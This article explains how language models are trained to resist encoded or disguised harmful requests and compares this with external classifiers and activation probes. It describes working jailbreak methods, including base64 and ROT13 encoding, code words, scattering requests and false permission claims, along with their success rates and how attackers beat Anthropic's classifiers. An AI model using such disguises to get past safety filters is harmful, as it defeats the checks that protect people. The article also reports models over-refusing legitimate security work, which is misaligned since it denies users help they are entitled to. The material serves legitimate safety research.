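# Training language models to resist disguised harmful requests, and how this differs from filtering them

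## What it means for a model to resist disguised requests

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models further trained by their developers to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse some requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon. People who want that help anyway sometimes disguise their request by writing it in a cipher, a little-used language or code words, and they may ask for the answer in the same form.

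A model resists disguised requests, as the term is used here, when it treats them as it would the same requests in plain words, declining the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones. Developers can train the model to do this, or they can use separate programs that scan the traffic and block whatever looks harmful.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

Models learn to refuse in the last and smallest part of training. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because the institute published the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a long first stage, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of crawled text, scientific papers and similar material. The model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and nothing in that stage teaches it to withhold any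 of that knowledge.

In supervised fine-tuning, which comes later, developers collect prompts together with the answers they want and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. Olmo 3's developers used about 2.27 million examples for the 7-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. Roughly 90,000 of these, or 4%, came from three collections of safety prompts.

Fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals goes by the name of refusal training. In the notation of *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training minimises

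$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_{\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the wanted answer, and π is the probability that the model, with weights θ, assigns to each token of that answer given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The dataset D mixes ordinary prompts with toxic ones whose wanted answer is a refusal. The same paper, drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making refusal pairs about 5% of the dataset is often enough for safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. But the sum covers only prompts in D, so the formula doesn't determine how the model responds to a harmful request in a notation that D lacks. That depends on how the training generalises.

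Developers usually follow this with training on comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, described in the overview *Large Language Models* (2026), people rank alternative answers to the same prompt. A second model learns from these rankings to score answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the scoring model and trains the chat model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a safety version of DPO in which the preferred answer is a human-written refusal and the rejected one is whatever the fine-tuned model produced.

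A developer can also write the reward by hand. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, had a judge model grade answers from 1 to 5 and converted the grades to a reward between 0 and 1. On a harmful request a clean refusal earned the full reward and complete help earned nothing. On a harmless request the scale ran the other way, so a model that refused everything would have lost half the game. (They used this reward mainly with an evolutionary search over the model's weights, and with reinforcement learning as a comparison.)

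The same researchers measured how often the released Olmo 3 7B models gave harmful help at each training stage on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The pretrained model did so 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction, lowering the rate to 3.0% for the version that answers directly and 8.9% for the version that reasons first. Preference tuning raised both rates, and after reinforcement learning they were 3.9% and 7.6%.

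### Jailbreaks, encodings and how to count them

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes a jailbreak attack more formally as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt P by sending a modified prompt P′. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Anthropic, which makes Claude, considers universal jailbreaks the kind most likely to cause real harm.

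Obfuscation means disguising a request or an answer to hide its meaning from whoever checks it. An encoding is an obfuscation that rewrites the text by a rule. ROT13 moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, which turns "The library opens at nine" into "Gur yvoenel bcraf ng avar". Anyone who knows ROT13 can restore the sentence by applying the rule again, but a filter that searches for the word "library" finds nothing. Such a filter also misses words written in Base64, which programmers use to pack data into ordinary characters, and words whose letters have been swapped for look-alikes from other alphabets. Some obfuscations follow no spelling rule. In tests at Anthropic, attackers got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings".

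The filters that disguised requests are meant to get past are external classifiers, which are separate models that block prompts or answers they classify as harmful.

Researchers usually score an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain harmful help. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, counts an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judge models call the response harmful, and divides by all attempts. The same model can have very different success rates per attempt and per request. Wei and colleagues scored a hypothetical attacker who tries 28 different jailbreaks on each request and needs only one to work. This attacker succeeded on all 32 requests in their main set.

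The opposite failure is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Models do this with plain text, typically when a safe question uses alarming words, but over-refusal is harder to spot when the text is encoded. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent four small open models harmful and harmless requests written in Unicode's mathematical bold letters. Mistral-7B refused every request of both kinds. Its attack success rate would look perfect, but it had not resisted the harmful requests in the sense defined above, because it could not decode the letters.

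### Who has to be able to read the text

A disguise works only if the text stays readable to those the attacker wants to reach and hidden from everyone the attacker wants to evade. Who falls into each group depends on what the attacker disguises.

When the request alone is disguised, the attack succeeds only if the model decodes the request well enough to answer it, any classifier on incoming prompts fails to detect its meaning, and the decoded request doesn't trigger the refusal that the plain wording would. The answer comes back in ordinary language, so the attacker needs no skill to use it, but a classifier that checks answers can read it just as easily.

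When only the answer is disguised, the request is still in plain language, so the attacker needs another way past the model's refusal training and any prompt classifier, such as an innocent pretext. The disguise helps get the answer past a classifier that checks outputs, provided the classifier can't interpret it. The model also has to write competently in the disguise, and the attacker has to be able to turn the result back into usable text. Some disguised answers make sense only alongside the prompt that set up the code words, which is why Anthropic's newer classifiers read the two together.

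When both the request and the answer are disguised, an attack succeeds only if the model can read and write in the disguise, the attacker can decode the answer, and every checker fails to catch the attack. This case requires the most capability from the model and leaves the least text readable without decoding.

Wei and colleagues tested all three cases with base64 on the 32 harmful requests mentioned above and labelled the responses by hand. The table shows the share of requests for which the model gave an on-topic answer.

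| What the attacker put in base64 | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 0% |
| The request | 9% | 0% |
| The answer | 6% | 3% |
| Both | 34% | 38% |

With 32 requests, a difference of three percentage points is one request, so the two middle rows are too close to rank. The jump in the last row, from at most three requests to eleven or twelve, is large enough to seem real. Asking for an encoded answer does not hide the request, so the jump needs another explanation. Wei and colleagues infer that refusals depend partly on what the model has already written. If so, half an answer in base64 is less likely to trigger a refusal than the same half in English, and the model's own refusal training is one of the safeguards a disguised answer has to get past.

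Disguising a request makes the model's answers less accurate, because a model reasons less well in an awkward notation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. (This is Jerry Wei of Anthropic, not the Alexander Wei of *Jailbroken*.) Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly in plain text, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, so an attacker using the first method would get poor help with chemistry, while the second method would give noticeably better help. The researchers worry more about the gap between the two attacks than about either score, because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

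### Why disguise gets past safety training

The idea of training against disguise goes back to the diagnosis in *Jailbroken*. Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" names competing objectives as one reason that safety training fails. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. For example, an attacker might set conditions on the form of the answer that any normal refusal would break. The model then has to either disobey a harmless-looking instruction or comply with the harmful request. To check that the conditions caused the model to comply, the researchers reversed them. GPT-4 complied with 25% of requests under the original conditions and none under the reversed ones.

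The other reason, mismatched generalisation, applies directly to encoded requests. Pretraining covers a far larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so the model learns abilities that safety training doesn't cover. Base64 is common enough in pretraining data that large models probably learn it there, but safety training probably contains no harmful requests in base64. The model can therefore follow a harmful request in base64 without having been taught to refuse requests in that form.

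A comparison between a weaker and a stronger model supports this, since the vulnerability appeared along with the ability to read base64. When both the request and the response were in base64, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear responses 91% of the time and harmful ones 3% of the time, because it mostly could not read the request. GPT-4 could read the requests and complied with a third of them. In 2023, GPT-4 could not yet follow ROT13 reliably, and 62% of its responses were unclear, but Wei and colleagues guessed that a successor might. They expected larger models to have more such gaps unless developers extended safety training to match.

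Their evidence is indirect, as they acknowledge, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disclosed what its safety training contained. The two mechanisms are also easy to combine. An attack that used base64 with two competing-objectives tricks succeeded on 56% of requests against GPT-4 and 66% against Claude v1.3, well above the rates for base64 alone.

The paper supports training models to resist disguised requests, but it also gives reason to doubt narrow fixes. It argues for safety-capability parity, the principle that a safeguard must be as sophisticated as the model it guards. For example, a filter that cannot decode base64 cannot flag a harmful request encoded in it. The model itself meets this condition more or less automatically, which is the best argument for training it to resist such requests. However, training against one kind of attack may leave a model open to others. Claude v1.3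 appears to have been trained specifically against harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the study failed on it, yet base64 attacks succeeded slightly more often on it than on GPT-4. Whether training on some encodings would protect a model against other encodings is a separate and harder question.

### The proposal, and how often attackers bother

Anthropic's January 2026 work on classifiers raised the idea again. Cunningham and colleagues list "training models to better resist obfuscation attempts" as a direction for future work, and Anthropic's public summary repeats it in nearly the same words. The idea takes up half a sentence in each, with no method or experiment. However, the researchers had just seen attackers use disguise to beat an earlier version of their own classifiers.

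Most misuse doesn't involve sophisticated encoding. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-intelligence group, published an analysis of prompt logs from hackers who had used AI coding tools to build malware, run scams and hunt for vulnerabilities. Talos found no such encoding in the logs. Mostly the hackers just claimed to have permission, saying that they owned the target machines or that the job was a bug bounty or a hacking competition, and the models often went along. Some obfuscated their requests without a cipher by splitting a job into harmless-looking parts, and one group did so by using neutral verbs so that nothing sounded like an attack. Models sometimes pushed back, in one case only after delivering the basic attack tool, and at least one hacker who met resistance switched to an uncensored model.

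The sample is clearly skewed. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Talos had the logs because the hackers exposed them online by mistake, so careful operators are probably missing. People who get what they want by claiming to have permission also have no reason to learn subtler methods. The logs therefore show the easiest method that worked against those models on those tasks. In security work, models also have to help many honest people with very similar requests.

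Franco's tests on newer models are consistent with this. Fixed disguises and templates, including base64, ciphers and role play, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against its Fable 5. An attacker model that kept rewording its request in response to the replies reached 8.5% and 5.0%, respectively. At least for well-known encodings that the attacker does not adapt, attacks succeeded far less often than they did against GPT-4 in 2023. However, Franco did not send harmless requests through the same encodings, so the low rates do not show whether the models understand the disguised requests or refuse anything odd.

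Disguise matters most when safeguards are strict. Anthropic's earlier classifiers checked both prompts and answers, but attackers seeking information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons got past them by scattering pieces of the request through harmless text, or by having the model write its answer in code.

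## What external classifiers do and where disguise defeats them

Anthropic has built two generations of external classifiers, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a constitution, a written list of what a model may and may not help with.

### The first generation

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote rules in ordinary language defining permitted and forbidden content. In the example from Anthropic's February 2025 announcement, the rules permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

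The researchers turned the rules into training data using a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to be useful but not to refuse. The model wrote questions for every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then translated and paraphrased these examples, put them into the style of known jailbreaks, and combined the changes. They also had the model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones, so the training data included plenty of disguised text. To reduce false alarms, they added harmless text from contractors.

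With this data they fine-tuned two language models. The input classifier reads the prompt. It learns to block harmful requests, and also prompts that try to set up a code with the model, since the answer might then make no sense to anyone who hadn't seen the prompt. The output classifier reads only the answer, and it works while the model is still writing. After each token it estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Training minimises

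$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here t is an answer of T tokens, y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not, and p is the classifier's estimate after the first T′ tokens. The sum penalises every estimate that is far from y, so recognising a harmful answer early lowers the loss. The first term is the usual next-token prediction loss, weighted by λ.

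Anthropic tested a prototype filter with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single method, for a reward of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which makes the result weaker evidence of robustness.

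Sharma and colleagues made the next version usable by building it on a smaller model, writing many more rules about harmless content and resetting the thresholds. On a synthetic test of about 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate fell from 86% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone to 4.4% with the classifiers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which is small enough to be due to chance, although the rise was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Running the classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%.

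The test included transformations such as ciphers and translations, some of which the researchers had kept out of the training data. The guarded system still refused over 95% of the attempts that used the held-out ones. Classifiers also did better when they had trained on more kinds of transformation. So a classifier can learn something about disguise in general, at least when the new disguises resemble those it trained on.

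The system did worse in a public demonstration in February 2025. It withstood attacks for the first five days, but in the last two, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports that the most successful strategies included using ciphers and encodings to get past the output classifier and replacing harmful words with innocent ones. The conditions favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader gave them instant feedback and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

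### Reading both sides of the exchange

Cunningham and colleagues name two attacks that got past these classifiers: reconstruction, which scatters a request in pieces, and output obfuscation, which disguises the answer. Both work because neither classifier receives the whole conversation.

Anthropic addressed this by replacing the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks the answer alongside the prompt as each batch of tokens arrives. This helps against split requests because a model that starts to answer one often reassembles the pieces in a form that resembles ciphers the classifier already recognizes. It also helps against code words because a strange remark about "flavourings" is easier to interpret next to the prompt that explains the term. The researchers needed no special training for this and gave the existing input classifier both the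 prompt and the answer.

Paid red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, then looked for "high-risk vulnerabilities". An attack counted as one if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which is about half the rate. These numbers are small, though. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up only about four.

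The exchange classifier also seemed to take more effort to break. Four jailbreaks got past the older design on all eight questions at half detail, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair because a larger model had to read the answers as well as the prompts.

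### What disguise costs the attacker

A disguise that gets past every classifier is no use to an attacker if the model can't think properly in it. Claude Opus 4's GPQA Diamond scores give a rough idea of how much ability the model loses. It kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under one attack and about half under the other. Neither attack used a disguise that depended on the prompt for its meaning, so the scores don't measure the loss from that kind, which exchange classifiers should be best at catching.

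Attackers are also less likely to succeed when a task has many steps. Sharma and colleagues sketched a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate of their most successful red-teamer. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a task is about 0.6%. They offer the model only as an illustration. It ignores, for example, that steps differ in difficulty and that a partial answer is sometimes enough.

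This protection may shrink as models improve. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the same requests with and without attacks on 11 models in *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments. In 20.3% of tests on five small open models, the model answered the plain request harmfully but gave no harmful answer after an attack rewrote it. The figure was 4.2% for six hosted models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. In some of these cases, the model couldn't follow the rewritten request. Part of the gap between the two groups may arise because a model that refuses more of the plain requests gives fewer harmful answers for an attack to disrupt.

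### The second generation

Running an exchange classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, and most traffic is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. This first classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the second, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. In their first attempt, both classifiers were language models, and about 10% of traffic reached the second. Together with other engineering improvements, this cut compute to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier needed alone.

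Robustness stayed about the same, with five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The final design uses a linear probe as its first stage. A language model turns each token it processes into long lists of numbers, its activations, and normally discards them afterwards. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads them. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

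$$p_t=\sigma\left(W^{\top}\psi_t+b\right)$$

The vector ψ holds the activations at token t from all the model's layers, W and b are learned parameters, and σ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds little computation. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

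Training a probe is harder than the formula suggests, because each training label covers a whole exchange but the probe has to score the answer while it is still being generated. If two exchanges begin identically and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the harmless opening they share. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that a harmless opening would have almost no effect. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token would not get an exchange flagged.

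On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, the probe was almost as good as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, with an attack success rate of about 1.4%. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

In principle, a probe has an advantage on disguised text. An external classifier has to decode the message itself, but a probe reads the activations of the target model, which has to understand the message for the attack to work. If the model has worked out what the message means, its activations may show it. Anthropic also argues that activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than the final answer. The support for this is indirect. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers.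 Researchers have to test directly whether a probe recognises a request in an unfamiliar encoding.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, an exchange classifier reads the conversation too, and the system combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Anthropic ran this system alongside live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts and 1,700 hours.

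Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the first generation's 0.38% to 0.05%. The redesign probably accounts for little of that drop. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older two-classifier design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the exchange classifier alone refused 0.038%. The clearest gain from the redesign is that the final system needs 3.5% of the compute of the rebuilt older one.

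Google has reached a similar arrangement, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble requests for ordinary security work. The best probes cost over 10,000 times less than asking a language model to classify each prompt. Using a probe and passing the uncertain 8% of cases to a language model gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though with wide error bars.

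The researchers also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until they changed how the probes combined scores across tokens. None of the improvements did much against adaptive attacks, which attackers design with the defence in mind.

### What a weak filter cannot read

External classifiers have to use less computation than the model they guard. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) points out that this makes them both attractive and vulnerable. An attacker can try to disguise a request so that uncovering it takes more computation than the filter can do, but no more than the model can.

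Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They assume the following:

- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- Its designers could try out prompts on the model during training, but the filter has no access to the model's weights when it runs.
- There are cryptographic puzzles that take a set amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut.
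- Innocent prompts are varied, and the filter has to let most of them through. (Otherwise it could just block everything.)

Given all this, there is at least one model for which harmful prompts can be written so that no filter of this kind can tell them from innocent ones.

They prove a related result about filtering answers, which holds even if the filter does more computation than the model. But the result concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as their example of a business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering the company away from certain customers. They accept that a filter on answers is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise, and readable instructions for making a known weapon seem much closer to that case.

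The theorem proves that there is a model with this weakness, not that every model has it, and the researchers designed the model in the proof to have it. They acknowledge in their 2025 preprint that its behaviour may be contrived. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), argues that a filter imposed by an outside body would have to work for any model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good argument against anyone who promises a guarantee, but it gives little indication of how often a well-made filter fails on a real model.

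They conclude more broadly that filtering requires about as much computation as the model itself, plus access to its internals, and that safety must therefore receive at least as many resources as capability. The theorem doesn't establish this for models in general. Anthropic's second-generation system also falls partly outside the theorem's assumptions, because its probe reads the model's activations. The probe does very little computation of its own but uses what the model has already computed.

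Real filters can also block or escalate text they can't read, as Anthropic's input classifier does with prompts meant to set up a code. This fails in the theorem because the harmful prompts there look exactly like innocent ones, whereas a paragraph of base64 is easy to tell apart from ordinary text. The drawback is that this approach also affects people who have a harmless reason to use base64.

Ball and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 1,097 jailbreak prompts and two open filters. Llama Guard 2, from Meta, let through 34% of the prompts as written and 66% to 88% under five different encodings. ShieldGemma, from Google, let through 79% as written, so encoding could not make it much worse. The results show the mismatch for filters with 8 billion and 2 billion parameters, but not how a larger classifier with encoded text in its training data would do.

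In a follow-up attack, Fairoze and colleagues hid requests in a simple cipher and got harmful answers from commercial chatbots, including Google's Gemini. Quanta Magazine describes this as a failure of the filters around the models, while Ball and colleagues describe it as a failure of the safety training inside them. Either way, the models' own training did not stop the answers, so the attack does not support relying on training alone.

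### The case for classifiers

Classifiers have practical advantages that the theorem doesn't affect. When attackers find a new method, the developer can add it to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain a fairly small model. The main model doesn't change, so the developer doesn't have to check whether the fix has made it worse at something else.

A developer can also offer one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable, the general-use configuration, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. When a request to the earlier Fable 5 was flagged, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered it instead.

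Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports Anthropic's statement that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such switch, but found the filters quite sensitive. The interruption rate could still be far higher than the 0.05% in the December 2025 trial, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests and the Fable filters cover more subjects. They suggest that the burden on ordinary users depends heavily on which subjects a developer covers and how cautious it chooses to be.

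The strongest evidence for classifiers comes from comparing the parts of Anthropic's first system. Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10% of the queries from their bug bounty against different configurations. A query succeeded if it got at least half the detail of an unguarded answer.

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
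| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

On these prompts, the classifiers provided nearly all the protection, and safety training added very little. Cunningham and colleagues, citing the first-generation paper, call classifier robustness "the primary determinant" of the whole system's robustness.

This comparison has two limitations. The attackers wrote these prompts to beat classifiers, often by rewording the questions until they were nearly harmless, which probably explains why even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers only 16% of the time. The safety training was also the ordinary kind that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had received by 2024. A model trained specifically to recognise disguised requests might have done better, but the comparison didn't include one.

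In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on attacks that had worked, but the improvement did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. This was one of their reasons for turning to classifiers. They give few details, so it is hard to tell whether the general approach failed or only their version of it.

Classifiers can also fail for reasons unrelated to encoding. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guard models in *When Refusal Looks Safe* and found that a superficial cue could change the verdict on a harmful answer even when its substance stayed the same. Smaller models were generally more vulnerable. Hong and colleagues add that checking answers comes too late when the model has already acted, for instance by using a tool.

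All of this assumes the developer runs the model. Anyone who has the weights can run it without the classifier or the probe. Refusal training is part of the weights, so every copy includes it, but Hong and colleagues list further fine-tuning and direct weight edits among the known ways to remove it.

| | External classifier | Linear probe | Training the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can read | Text it can decode for itself; an exchange classifier also sees the prompt that explains a code | Whatever shows in the guarded model's activations | Whatever the model can decode |
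| Cost per query | 23.7% more compute for Anthropic's first pair; much less if it reads only escalated traffic | Close to zero | None, unless the model reasons before answering |
| Speed of update | Fast: change the rules, generate data, retrain a smaller model | Fast, but a new model needs a new probe | Slow: retrain the main model and test it again |
| Harm to ordinary use | Blocks or reroutes some harmless requests and leaves other answers alone | The same, with more false alarms on science in Anthropic's test | Over-refusal, and possible side effects on other answers |
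| Once the weights are public | Anyone can leave it out | Anyone can leave it out | It stays until someone trains or edits it away |

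## Choosing the target behaviour and building the training data

Before writing training examples, a developer has to decide what the model should do with encoded text. Much of this text is harmless. Programmers paste in base64 strings from configuration files, students ask for help with cipher exercises, and security analysts and content moderators need to read messages that other people have disguised.

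### Four possible targets

The simplest rule is to refuse all encoded text. The model can follow this rule even for encodings it can't read. But the rule turns away all the people described above, and it doesn't catch code words or innocent-sounding rewording, which look like ordinary English.

A developer could instead train the model to refuse to decode harmful text. Programmers and students would rarely notice. The refusals would mostly affect analysts, moderators, and anyone who receives an encoded threat and wants to know what it says.

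Under a third rule, the model decodes the text, judges the content, and then answers or declines as it would if the text were in plain language. This separates decoding a message from acting on it, so the model can explain a coded threat to the person who received it but still decline a coded request for a weapon.

Under this rule, models also repeat the mistakes they make on plain-language requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models refused 12.2% of 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them. A model that decodes a request perfectly but judges it by its vocabulary will still refuse legitimate requests from security analysts.

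Under the fourth rule, the model gives its answer in plain language even when the user asks for a disguised one. This keeps the answer readable for any classifier that checks it. The rule inconveniences people who write puzzles or need a base64 string for a program, and it would need an exception for foreign languages. It also doesn't determine whether the model should answer at all, so a developer would have to combine it with another rule.

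| Request | Refuse all encoded text | Refuse to decode harmful content | Decode, judge, then answer or decline | Answer only in plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless question in base64 | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| "What does this coded threat say?" | Refuses | Refuses | Decodes it | Depends on the other rule |
| A harmful question in base64 | Refuses | Refuses | Declines | Depends on the other rule |
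| A harmless question, with the answer to be in ROT13 | Refuses | Answers in ROT13 | Answers in ROT13 | Answers in English |

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the fourth rule. It tested harmful requests on older chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Where the model had understood a request sent as a single message, attacks succeeded 38.6% of the time if they asked for the answer in a simple cipher and 22.9% if they didn't. For requests spread over several messages, the rates were 54.1% and 26.7%. Across all attempts, the cipher made almost no difference, probably because the models often wrote it badly.

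### Refusing an instruction or withholding harmful text

The choice between the second and third rules depends on whether decoding a harmful message is itself harmful. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, argue that this depends on what the message contains. Decoding a harmful instruction produces only the instruction, so they count a refusal as a mistake. If the hidden text is a harmful answer, decoding it produces harmful material, and the model should withhold it.

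They tested this with 278 texts, of which 78 were harmless, 100 were harmful instructions and 100 were the openings of harmful answers. They put each text into nine ciphers, giving 2,502 samples, and asked five models to decode them. For each model they calculated two differences in decoding accuracy:

$$\Delta_{\text{IR}}=\text{Perf}(\text{harmless})-\text{Perf}(\text{harmful instructions})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{resp}}=\text{Perf}(\text{harmless})-\text{Perf}(\text{harmful answers})$$

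By this standard, a good model decodes harmful instructions almost as often as harmless texts, but decodes harmful answers much less often. None of the five models met it. On the four easiest ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decoded 71% of the harmless texts, 46% of the harmful instructions and 51% of the harmful answers. It therefore decoded the instructions slightly less often than the answers, the opposite of the intended result. GPT-4o scored 48%, 42% and 47%, so it hardly distinguished between the three.

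Accuracy is a rough measure of refusal, because it also falls when a model makes mistakes. In Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet, Claude's exact matches fell from 90% on harmless texts to 58% on harmful instructions. But a score that gives credit for partly correct text fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, which looks more like small mistakes than refusals. In the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, both scores fell by about a third, which fits refusals better.

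Maskey and colleagues also tried several defences on GPT-4o, two of which resemble the rules above. A perplexity filter, which blocks text made of improbable sequences of characters, acted much like a rule against all encoded text. It cut exact decoding of harmless Caesar texts from 90% to 10%, yet it let Morse code through. The other defence had the model check its own output. Accuracy on harmless texts stayed at 48%, while accuracy fell from 42% to 6% on harmful instructions and from 47% to 2% on harmful answers. The check was very good at separating harmful content from harmless content, but it didn't distinguish between reporting a harmful instruction and following it.

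OpenAI takes a similar view of decoding. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker, excludes attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for something like a translation, because the user learns nothing materially new. The blogger thezvi writes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that OpenAI's published rules let its models transform most restricted material that a user supplies, but not sexual content involving minors.

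This reasoning holds only when the user can already read the text. Someone who has obtained encoded weapon instructions but can't decode them would get new information from the decoded text. A developer who adopts the third rule therefore needs the model to judge what new information its output would give the user, even when the task is only to decode.

### Judging the output as well as the intent

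OpenAI developed a training method around this kind of judgement. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) begin with a weakness of ordinary refusal training, which is that the model learns to judge requests by whether the user seems to mean harm. They asked OpenAI's o3 twice for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound at a distance. It answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

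Safe-completion training teaches the model to give as much help as the safety rules allow. In the first stage, a reasoning model receives each prompt with the relevant safety rules and chooses whether to answer directly, give general information without the dangerous details, or refuse and suggest alternatives. The developers then train the new model on the resulting reasoning and answers, without showing it the rules.

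The second stage is reinforcement learning. One model scores the safety of each answer, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

As an illustration, suppose a detailed weapon recipe scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while a refusal with useful safe information might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The reward therefore encourages the model to find the safe part of an answer, and it penalises minor violations less than serious ones.

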